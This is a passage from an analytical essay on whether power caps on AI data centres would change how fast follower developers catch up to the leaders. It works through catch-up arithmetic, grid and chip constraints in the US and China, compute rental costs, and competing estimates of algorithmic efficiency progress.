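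Finally, the largest developers' lead doesn't stop others from using older capabilities to cause harm, if a less advanced model is good enough to help someone make a weapon. The largest developers also may not be the first to develop a dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 used, and that similar tools could help with biological weapons. Even when a leader has a dangerous capability first, it may not notice until the model is in wide use, so the time to prepare can be shorter than the lead.

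A leader could use its stronger models for defence, and could run far more copies of them than an attacker could. This may work in cybersecurity, where the leader can find and fix weaknesses before others exploit them, but it may not in biology, where even a very capable protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

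## How a power cap changes the time followers need to catch up

A power cap wouldn't necessarily help followers reach existing AI capabilities sooner, even though it would make efficiency the main source of progress. A follower reaches a fixed capability sooner only if its own effective compute grows faster, and a cap can slow that growth even as it raises the share that comes from efficiency.

### A larger share of slower growth

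Suppose a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year and its algorithmic efficiency sixfold, so that its effective compute grows 24-fold. On a log scale, efficiency accounts for ln 6 / ln 24, or 56%, of that growth. If a power cap then freezes training compute, efficiency accounts for all the growth, but it still improves only sixfold a year, so effective compute grows sixfold instead of 24-fold.

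Efficiency may already account for most AI progress, as Kaplan believes. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60–80% of progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs and more spending on data. If the rest came entirely from larger runs, freezing everyone's compute would slow progress to 60–80% of its previous pace. A follower improving as fast as the leader would then take 25–67% longer to reach any level the leader had already reached. This delay would be shorter if efficiency accounted for a larger share of progress, but followers would still lose some time.

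### The catch-up time

The number of years a follower needs to reach the leader's present level is

T = ln R / ln(a × c),

where R is the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's, a is the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, and c is the yearly growth in the follower's training compute.

Suppose the leader has 100 times the follower's compute and algorithms improve sixfold a year for both, the rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). If the follower's compute doubles every year, its effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and it reaches the leader's starting level in ln 100 / ln 12 = 1.85 years. If a cap freezes the follower's compute, its effective compute grows only sixfold a year, and it needs ln 100 / ln 6 = 2.57 years.

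The leader's growth rate doesn't appear in the formula, so capping only the leader doesn't change this date, though it does change how far ahead the leader will be by then. In the table, the leader's compute quadruples every year without a cap and the follower's doubles. The "new capability" is one the leader would reach in two years without a cap.

| Whose compute the cap freezes | Years until follower reaches leader's present level | Leader's compute advantage after two years | Years until leader reaches new capability | Years until follower reaches it | Lag (years) |
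|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1.85 | 400 times | 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Leader's only | 1.85 | 25 times | 3.5 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Both | 2.57 | 100 times | 3.5 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Follower's only | 2.57 | 1,600 times | 2.0 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

A power cap never lets the follower reach a capability sooner than it would have without one. When the cap freezes only the leader's compute, the follower's lag for the new capability falls from 2.4 years to about ten months, but only because the leader gets there later. Someone who wants followers to be competitive may welcome the shorter lag, but the follower still reaches the capability on the same date, and that date is what matters for when a dangerous capability will be widely available.

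With both developers under the cap, algorithms would have to improve 12-fold a year, twice as fast as assumed, to bring the first figure back to 1.85 years. Anyone who expects a general cap to speed up the spread of existing capabilities therefore has to show that scarcity makes efficiency improve much faster. Scarcity might instead slow efficiency gains. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as depending on compute for experiments, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured progress came from growing compute budgets. If a cap slowed algorithmic progress to threefold a year, the follower would need 4.2 years.

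Under a real power cap, the follower would catch up a little sooner than the table shows, because developers can replace their chips with more efficient ones. With Epoch AI's 40% annual gain in energy efficiency, both developers' effective compute would grow 8.4-fold a year, and the follower would need 2.16 years, which is still longer than without a cap. If only the leader could afford new chips, the follower would need the full 2.57 years, and the leader's advantage in compute would nearly double in two years.

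By the same arithmetic, the leader's lead in time can change even if the ratio of its compute to the follower's stays constant. Suppose the leader always has 100 times as much compute. If both developers' compute quadruples every year and their effective compute grows 24-fold, the follower is ln 100 / ln 24 = 1.45 years behind. If a cap freezes both developers' compute, their effective compute grows only sixfold a year, and the follower is ln 100 / ln 6 = 2.57 years behind. The cap lengthens the lead by more than a year without changing the ratio.

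All these figures assume that the follower gets each algorithmic gain immediately and progresses at a steady pace. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a follower catching up with a paused leader, gives a reason to expect progress to slow near the end. A follower that is far behind can learn a lot from the leader. As it gets closer, it has less to learn and has to rely on its own research, which a shortage of compute slows down. In one version of the model, a follower that starts six months behind takes 9.1 months to catch up.

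### One training run or a whole fleet

The row of the table that applies depends on what the cap limits. A cap on the power of a single training run would affect different developers from a cap on the total power of all the data centres a company uses.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days has to average 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. If the chips reach 40% of their peak speed, as assumed earlier, the run needs a peak of

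10²⁶ FLOP / (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds × 0.4) ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second,

or about 32,500 H100 chips working in a 16-bit format. Colossus 2, with its recent Nvidia chips, has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. If its chips, like the H100, run 16-bit operations at half their 8-bit speed, the run needs 27 megawatts of IT power there. Epoch AI estimates that cooling, lighting and power losses raise a facility's peak demand to 1.4 times its IT power, which brings the total to about 38 megawatts. The older H100s would need about 56 megawatts, and the Huawei chips at Horinger about 96.

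So one such run would take only 2–3% of the IT power of Colossus 2. The 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI estimates for all AI chips sold through 2025 could supply nearly 800 of these runs at once. Many models need less than this. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under 10²⁶ operations, a figure that, according to backslashN, includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

A cap on a leader's total power would therefore leave it plenty for the final training run. The leader would have to cut experiments or the service it sells to customers, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a lab divides its compute, which would help outsiders tell. A smaller developer has less choice in how it divides its power. If it had the whole of Horinger, the same run would use 40% of the site's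 IT power for three months.

A power cap on single training runs could leave followers unaffected. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* puts the largest run in Epoch AI's database at over 100 megawatts as of August 2026. A limit of 100 megawatts per run would therefore affect only the very largest runs, a case close to the row where the cap freezes only the leader's compute. But the leader could still increase its compute by training at 100 megawatts for six months instead of three, or by running several smaller projects side by side.

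Epoch AI forecasts that the largest single training run will draw 4–16 gigawatts in 2030. Reaching even 4 gigawatts from 100 megawatts in 2026 would require power draw to grow about 2.5-fold a year, compared with about 1.6-fold a year since GPT-3 in Poleg's data. If the forecast is right, local electricity shortages will start to limit individual runs, beginning with the leaders' runs.

### American grids and Chinese chips

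In the United States, the most immediate problem is connecting to the grid. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) reports that the median wait for a new power plant rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. In Texas, data centres with a combined demand of 143.5 gigawatts were seeking connections in October 2025, while the state's main grid had never supplied more than 85.9 gigawatts at once. The queue overstates demand because developers often apply for several sites and build on one. Across US grids, applicants have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000.

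Generating capacity is also getting tight in some places. PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves an area between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* that PJM fell short of its target for reserve capacity as data centres grew, then delayed an auction for backup supplies after the federal regulator approved only part of its plan. Patel (2026) reports in *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* that PJM is also introducing rules for cutting data centres' consumption.

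Such rules need not limit power use much. Utilities build grids to meet peak demand, which lasts only a few hours a year. Ostrovsky writes that if data centres could cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, by partly shutting down at those times, US grids would have room for another 76 gigawatts. Spread evenly over the year, that cut would lengthen a 90-day training run by about five hours. However, shutting down part of a large run at short notice is technically difficult, and operators would already be doing it if it were easy.

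Large developers can also get around the queue for grid power by generating their own. When xAI's first Memphis site opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. A small developer is unlikely to have the money for that. But shortages of equipment and skilled labour, along with local opposition, threaten even projects backed by big technology companies, according to Martucci (2026) in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*.

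The time followers need to catch up also depends on how grid operators allocate scarce connections. They mostly serve applicants in order of arrival, which gives a rich developer no formal priority. Works in Progress recommends auctioning faster treatment. That would probably get the most valuable projects connected sooner, but it would also let the leaders outbid everyone else.

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (2026). Running every AI chip sold worldwide through 2025 at full load for a year would take about 2.5% of China's output. China added about 550 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, compared with 53 in the United States, according to *AI电力战决定胜负 中国2025新增容量近美10倍* (2026), from the financial news site CFi.CN. The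 Chinese government plans to add another 1,500 gigawatts by 2030.

These capacity figures somewhat overstate how much electricity China will gain, because two-thirds of the planned growth is renewable, and wind and solar plants produce well below their maximum most of the time. But China is combining these plants with batteries to offer data centres cheaper and more reliable power (Liu, 2026, *China Bets on Renewable Energy to Gain an AI Edge*). OpenAI has warned that the United States can't keep its advantage in AI if this "electron gap" persists, and Elon Musk has predicted that China will far exceed the rest of the world in computing power. Both have an interest in faster approval for American power projects.

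So far, a shortage of chips limits Chinese developers more than a shortage of power. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as the leader in energy, and the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing. Epoch AI finds that Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Multiplied together, these ratios imply that Nvidia would produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2028, down from about 200 times in 2026.

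Extra electricity can make up for part of this. Epoch AI projects that by early 2028 Horinger will need about twice as much power as in November 2026 but will have only 1.7 times as much computing capacity. A developer with plenty of cheap power can still use these less efficient chips. Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI describes the tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

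An electricity shortage only in the United States would therefore be closest to the row where the cap freezes only the leader's compute. Chinese followers wouldn't reach today's American capabilities any sooner, but the Americans would have a smaller lead by then. How fast the gap narrowed would depend mostly on China's supply of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If American companies couldn't power all the chips they had ordered, Nvidia would have more to sell elsewhere, and US export rules would determine how many went to China.

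An international agreement that gave both countries the same number of megawatts would still leave them with unequal computing, because Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much computing from a megawatt as Horinger does. If algorithms improved sixfold a year and nothing else grew, the follower would need about six months to make up that difference alone.

### Owners and renters

Many followers own no data centres and rent chips by the hour. When compute is scarce, they pay more, while a developer with its own chips and an existing grid connection can carry on as before.

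The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17–21% from 1 October 2026 (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). But advertised rates can mislead. In one week that October, the median advertised price for renting an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 (EconoTimes, 2026, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*).

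At $2.74 an hour, renting 32,500 H100s for 90 days would cost about $190 million. A 20% rise in rent would add nearly $40 million. A follower that couldn't raise its budget would get 17% less compute, and at a sixfold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency it would need about five weeks to make up the loss. If rents doubled, it would need about four and a half months. Both delays are short compared with the 2.57 years in the example, unless rents keep rising every year.

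Electricity is a small part of the rent. The run on H100s would use about 120 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost less than $20 million even at the average US household price of 16 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling the price of electricity would add only about 10% to the cost of the run. A power shortage would hurt renters mainly by limiting how many chips data centres could switch on, which would let data centre owners charge more for the chips still running.

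Prices at the end of November gave no clear sign of scarcity. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) shows rental prices for two of Nvidia's recent chips moving in opposite directions within a week. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Neither report separates the effect of electricity from that of chip supply or demand, so they provide little evidence of how far a power cap would raise rents.

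Some large developers also rent compute, but a leader with a whole site reserved for its use, as OpenAI has at Abilene, is in much the same position as an owner. Developers that rent on demand are the most exposed to a shortage, and a power cap could leave them with less compute than before even if it didn't apply to them directly.

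## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to 60-fold a year. Much of the spread comes from researchers measuring different things. Some measured how quickly the best developers' methods improve, and others measured how soon anyone matches an old result with less compute. One widely quoted figure is for the cost of running models, not training them.

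### Measuring progress by loss and by test scores

Ho and colleagues published the standard historical estimate in 2024, using results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, which MIRI summarises as threefold. The estimate excludes any gains from reinforcement learning, and the data stop before developers began training models to reason.

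Ho also led the work on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which uses test scores and so takes in the later stages of training. No single test works for long, because early models score close to zero on the hard ones and recent models close to 100% on the easy ones. The researchers therefore put models and tests on one scale, using the equation

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test scores 50%. They fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, which lets them compare two models that never took the same test.

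On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The researchers then used the training compute of frontier models to separate the gains due to more compute from those due to better software. They found that the training compute needed for a given capability falls to about a sixth of its previous level each year.

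A single number for capability leaves out how a model's ability varies between skills. Claude models, for example, did better than the equation predicted on a coding test and worse on one involving images. The sixfold rate is an average over skills, so a follower interested in only one skill might face a different rate.

### The cheapest model to reach each score

MIRI gets its much higher estimate with a simpler method. It picks a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten common benchmarks, and finds the models that reached that score with less training compute than any model before them. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of these models' training compute over time. The slope gives the yearly fall in compute for that score, and MIRI repeats this for scores of 5, 10, 15 and so on.

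Between March 2023 and July 2025, eight models successively lowered the compute needed to reach a score of 20, and the trend line through them falls 8.6-fold a year. The median rate across all the scores is 16-fold a year. MIRI also calculates a weighted average, using weights it chose by judgement, of 57-fold a year, which it rounds to 60.

The rates for individual scores vary enormously. For a score of 45, six models released within seven months give a rate of 30,000-fold a year. Dropping that score would lower the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold, so the median is the safer of the two headline figures. MIRI accepted neither figure as it stood and expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

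One critic argued that two inefficient models drove the result. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 are reputed to have reached high scores by using a huge amount of compute to make up for mediocre methods. Even an ordinary model looks extremely efficient if it is the next to match such a score. MIRI reran the analysis without either model, and the weighted average fell to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the original argument was wrong, but still thought the drop in the average was large for the removal of two data points.

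The critic's other three objections are harder to answer. Developers are more likely to have tuned later models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions end up in training data over time. Later models also tend to reason for longer before they answer, which replaces some training compute with test-time compute. All three make the training compute needed for a given capability appear to fall faster than the total compute needed for it.

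Even so, the two sides ended up fairly close. The critic agreed that threefold is too low for this kind of progress. When asked for a prediction, the critic chose DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model from September 2025 that needed an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The critic expected someone to match its score a year later with about 3 × 10²³. That would be a 13-fold fall, with an 80% interval equivalent to roughly 4- to 60-fold.

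### Why catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier

MIRI measured catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to repeat something a model has already done. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best available methods, which determines how far a leader could advance with the compute it already has. The sixfold estimate from frontier models is closer to a measure of frontier progress.

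Suppose a leader in a hurry uses wasteful methods and spends 10²⁶ operations to reach a score that the best methods of the day could have reached with 10²⁵. A month later, a follower gets the same score using the best methods. The compute used to reach that score has fallen tenfold without any new invention, so a leader that was already using the best methods gains nothing.

Followers have other advantages. They know that the goal is achievable and often roughly how the leader got there, and they can train on the stronger model's outputs. A leader trying something for the first time has to spend resources on approaches that fail.

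Frontier progress is also much harder to measure than catch-up progress, which can be measured using only release dates, scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring how far methods have improved at the largest scale would require training a model with last year's methods and this year's compute. That would be expensive and produce a poor model, so researchers usually train a series of small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

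Those estimates are often missing for closed models, which can skew MIRI's figures. If the first model to reach a score was an efficient closed model that MIRI had to leave out, the line starts too late and too high, so the fall looks too steep. Leaving out an efficient later model makes the fall look too shallow. The critic suggested keeping two figures, one for catching up with models like Grok and Llama and one for catching up with GPT, Claude and Gemini. The second figure is probably lower, and it would usually matter more for dangerous capabilities because the developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini tend to reach them first.

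### Doubts about the whole measure

Three estimates of algorithmic progress are similar, but Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that they agree by accident. The estimates are an eight-month halving time from Ho and colleagues, Amodei's guess in early 2025 of about fourfold a year, and a threefold rate from *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues.

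*The Price of Progress* measures the cost of getting answers of a given quality from open models, after adjusting for the fall in hardware prices. Byrnes thinks the threefold figure is right, but it applies to inference, so it helps show who can afford to run a capable model and is little evidence of who can train one.

Byrnes thinks the eight-month figure is mostly an artefact of growing training runs. The switch to the transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against the amount of data both save more compute in larger runs. As runs grew, Ho and colleagues' method therefore counted the increasing savings from these old inventions as new progress each year.

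Amodei's figure of a fourfold gain per year would compound to about 16,000-fold if it had held for seven years, which Byrnes does not find credible. Byrnes suspects that companies count some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and coordinating them cuts its utilisation from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore it to 60%, the company might call this a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, even though its compute figures already count the new chips at the usual utilisation.

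Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have cut the compute needed by less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The largest improvement, perhaps a two- to threefold saving, is the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each token. Engineering tricks can help a lot at first, but their gains are limited because a chip can't run beyond full capacity. Byrnes attributes much of the remaining progress to better data, and considers reasoning training important but not an efficiency gain.

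As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, learning algorithms for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8. Excluding hardware, those estimates imply a 100-fold reduction in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year.

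That is a catch-up rate, and it is far below MIRI's. But GPT-2 is much weaker than anything developers compete over today, and the comparison leaves out the gains from later training. Byrnes wrote the post quickly and has never trained a language model, so his split is best treated as a plausible hypothesis.

The objection affects the explanation of progress more than its speed. Someone who can reproduce a dangerous model with a tenth of the compute benefits equally whether the saving comes from algorithms or data. But the source affects whether they can get the saving. A follower can copy a published architecture for free, whereas the leading companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from human experts and have no reason to share it.

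### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

Outsiders had to make all these estimates without much information from the leading companies. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released some.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fit two straight lines to Pachocki's figures for the loss of 13 models on OpenAI's own code. The loss falls by 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At those rates, it fell more in the nine months after February 2026 than in the three years before. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, and that the improvement began with GPT-5.3.

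A graph of loss against time can't show whether OpenAI's pretraining methods stalled for three years and then improved suddenly, because it combines the effects of better methods and larger training runs. During the flat years, OpenAI may have used better methods to train cheaper models with the same loss, a saving that would help followers. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute in place of dates. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a rate of algorithmic progress from the curve.

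Two broader capability indices don't show the same break in the curve, so the break also doesn't mean that capabilities are improving seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests that this could be because models differ in how well they use several output tokens, whereas loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time.

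Capability can also rise with no change in loss, as it did from GPT-4o to o1. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that the later model o3 also has roughly the same loss as GPT-4o, but its capability score is 22 points higher. That equals about 16 months of progress at Epoch AI's usual rate for the frontier, 16.6 points a year.

Ivanov estimates that about half of the progress in open-weight models happens in this way. He fitted an equation that predicts a reasoning model's capability score from its base model's loss and its release date. If two models have the same loss but one came out a year later, the later one scores 6.9 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is about half of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improve in total. The result is nearly the same whether he measures loss on code, web pages or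 other text. This partly answers Ord's objection to OpenAI's curve that newer models may predict code better simply because developers train them on more of it.

If this holds more widely, an estimate like that of Ho and colleagues leaves out about half of the progress. As a rough illustration, suppose better pretraining methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, and improvements in training after pretraining cut it threefold again, for a combined ninefold reduction. This probably overstates the efficiency gain, because developers have also been using more compute for reinforcement learning and for longer reasoning.

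Kaplan published a loss curve for Anthropic's models too, and said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, added that some took far fewer and that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish credits better algorithms with much of the recent gain in capability and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even without much larger training runs. Since June, Anthropic has proposed that rules for large developers apply from 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶.

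The disclosure has already changed some outside estimates. In the discussion of backslashN's post, Nesov recalls guessing that the Claude Opus 4 series took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but now thinks some of those models took less than 10²⁶. Nesov also guesses that new methods in 2026 gave about a threefold gain in effective compute. If Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, reproducing it with the new methods would still take about 10²⁶.

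The frontier of 2026 takes less compute to reach than most people thought, so more followers already have enough. But this is a one-time correction to the estimate of compute needed, and it isn't evidence of how fast that amount falls each year. If Anthropic's models were efficient from the start, followers have less waste to remove, and the compute needed may fall more slowly than it did after Grok 3. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, a follower without its methods would need more than 10²⁶ operations to begin with.

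Companies presumably know their own rates of progress, and Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold a year. He guesses that companies measure the rate by using last year's scaling curve to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match a new model, then dividing that by the compute the new model used. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations and the new model took 3 × 10²⁵, the gain is about threefold. A rate measured this way would be somewhat lower under a power cap, because it includes gains that appear only when training runs grow.

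### The rate that matters for proliferation

For each rate of decline, the table shows how long a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute would take to reach the leader's current capability if the follower's compute stayed fixed.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Years to close a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithms since 2018 | 1.3-fold | 18 |
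| nanochat and GPT-2 | Catch-up, 2019 to 2026 | 1.9-fold | 7.0 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining loss, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold | 4.4 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Test scores of frontier models | 6-fold | 2.6 |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 57-fold | 1.1 |

The right figure for proliferation is a catch-up rate based on what models can do, because proliferation depends on when other actors can reach a fixed capability. Any reduction in the compute needed lets them reach it sooner, whether it comes from a better architecture, better data or learning from the leader. A rate based on loss leaves out gains from the later stages of training, and a frontier rate leaves out the advantages of going second. The frontier rate is still the right one for estimating how far a leader could advance under a cap.

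I would put the catch-up rate at around tenfold a year.

The most stable part of MIRI's data, three scores tracked for more than two years, supports this. The compute needed to reach those scores fell 8.6-, 11- and 16-fold a year. All three series start from the same model, so an error in its estimated compute would affect them all, and tuning models for benchmarks probably makes the falls look steeper than they were. The critic's forecast of 13-fold a year is within that range. The evidence is consistent with anything from fivefold to 20-fold a year.

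If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, the follower in the table would need two years, about seven months less than at the sixfold frontier rate. This supports the view that efficiency spreads existing capabilities quickly. But the extra speed does not help a follower overtake the leader, because it comes from repeating what the leader has already done.

The assumed rate of progress greatly affects who could reproduce today's models. A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 38 megawatts on chips like those at Colossus 2. If the compute required falls tenfold a year, the same result would need about 380 kilowatts on the same chips after two years. At threefold a year it would need about 4 megawatts, and at 60-fold about 11 kilowatts, less than a single rack of modern AI servers draws.

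## Whether efficiency gains work for developers with little compute

The catch-up times so far assume that a better method saves the same share of compute at every budget, but the savings from scale-dependent improvements vary with the size of the training run. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers, in which an old model design needs 10% more compute to match a new design trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, and four times as much to match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

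Suppose the gain rises steadily between those two points on a log scale, and researchers keep finding methods of this kind. The table shows how many of these methods a developer with fixed compute would need to match a model that the leader has already trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Developer's compute (FLOP) | Gain from each method | Methods needed | Methods needed if every gain were 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
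| 10²³ | 2.4-fold | 6 | 4 |
| 10²² | 1.8-fold | 12 | 5 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1-fold | 121 | 9 |

A follower's handicap depends heavily on how little compute it has. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute has to wait for two more methods than it otherwise would, while one with 10²⁰ FLOP has almost no chance of catching up.

### How much past progress depended on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from the same MIT group as *Meek Models*, looked for the changes that produced past efficiency gains. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The MIT researchers could find less than a hundredth of that gain in small models.

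They began with ablations, changing one component at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The model was a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A newer placement of normalisation, the step that keeps the numbers inside a model in a stable range, reduced the compute needed the most, by a factor of 1.87. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, reduced it by a factor of 1.67. The factor was 1.44 for a newer way of encoding word order and 1.17 for a newer activation function, the simple calculation inside each artificial neuron. The schedule for shrinking the training steps made a difference of under 5%.

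These gains also overlap. When the researchers undid four of the changes at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although multiplying the separate gains predicts 3.55 times. They then counted the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer, and added published estimates for better data and other changes. This brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a 290-fold gap.

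To explain the gap, they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted each with a scaling law of the same form as the one in *Meek Models*:

L − 1.9 = A × C^−α

The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Increasing compute tenfold therefore removes 19% of the transformer's reducible loss but only 14% of the LSTM's, and the gap widens with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold.

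A transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. The smaller changes since 2017 therefore seem to help about equally at every scale the researchers tested.

They identified one other scale-dependent change, the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. The old and new rules give similar results in the range of the original experiments but diverge in larger runs. The calculated gain from the correction was 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's benchmark for 2023. At that scale, the switch to an early transformer gave a 352-fold gain and everything else gave 2.6-fold, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the combined gain on a log scale. MIT FutureTech gave the share as 91% for an earlier version of the paper, which extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

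For a developer with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same curves imply about 20-fold total progress, less than the 32-fold gain the researchers expect from ten years of hardware improvement.

The total is very uncertain. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises the extrapolation across roughly five orders of magnitude. It also cites a year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale dependence does.

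Progress on small models may also have been faster than the paper implies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits algorithms with a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss. That is about 2.5-fold a year for a model that takes very little compute today. But faster chips also shorten training time, and Byrnes found a gain of about 100-fold in a similar comparison after excluding hardware.

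### Old gains and new ones

Followers already have both of the large gains in the MIT paper. Every serious developer uses transformers and knows how to balance model size against data, so neither gives today's leaders a private advantage. How much new methods help followers will depend on whether the gains over their current models are scale-dependent.

The past rate of efficiency progress is a poor guide to whether efficiency gains work for developers with little compute. The MIT researchers illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture-of-experts, which they assume always doubles efficiency. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

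Mixture-of-experts is probably scale-dependent, according to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both studies find that the gain rises with compute.

Later stages of training may favour large models even more. Reinforcement learning strengthens the behaviour that led to success, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Forethought cites work in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than large ones, but nobody has measured how the gain varies with compute. Epoch AI suggests that training a model the size of GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste of time.

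These doubts affect the headline rates too. The sixfold annual figure in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that gains are the same at every scale. The researchers left testing this for later because they lacked frontier models trained at sufficiently different scales. If the assumption is wrong, the figure is probably too high for small developers. But that would not overturn the convergence result from Fogelson and colleagues at MIT, who note that a method with a better exponent acts like faster growth in the leader's budget, which their proof already allows for.

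### Experiments at two model sizes

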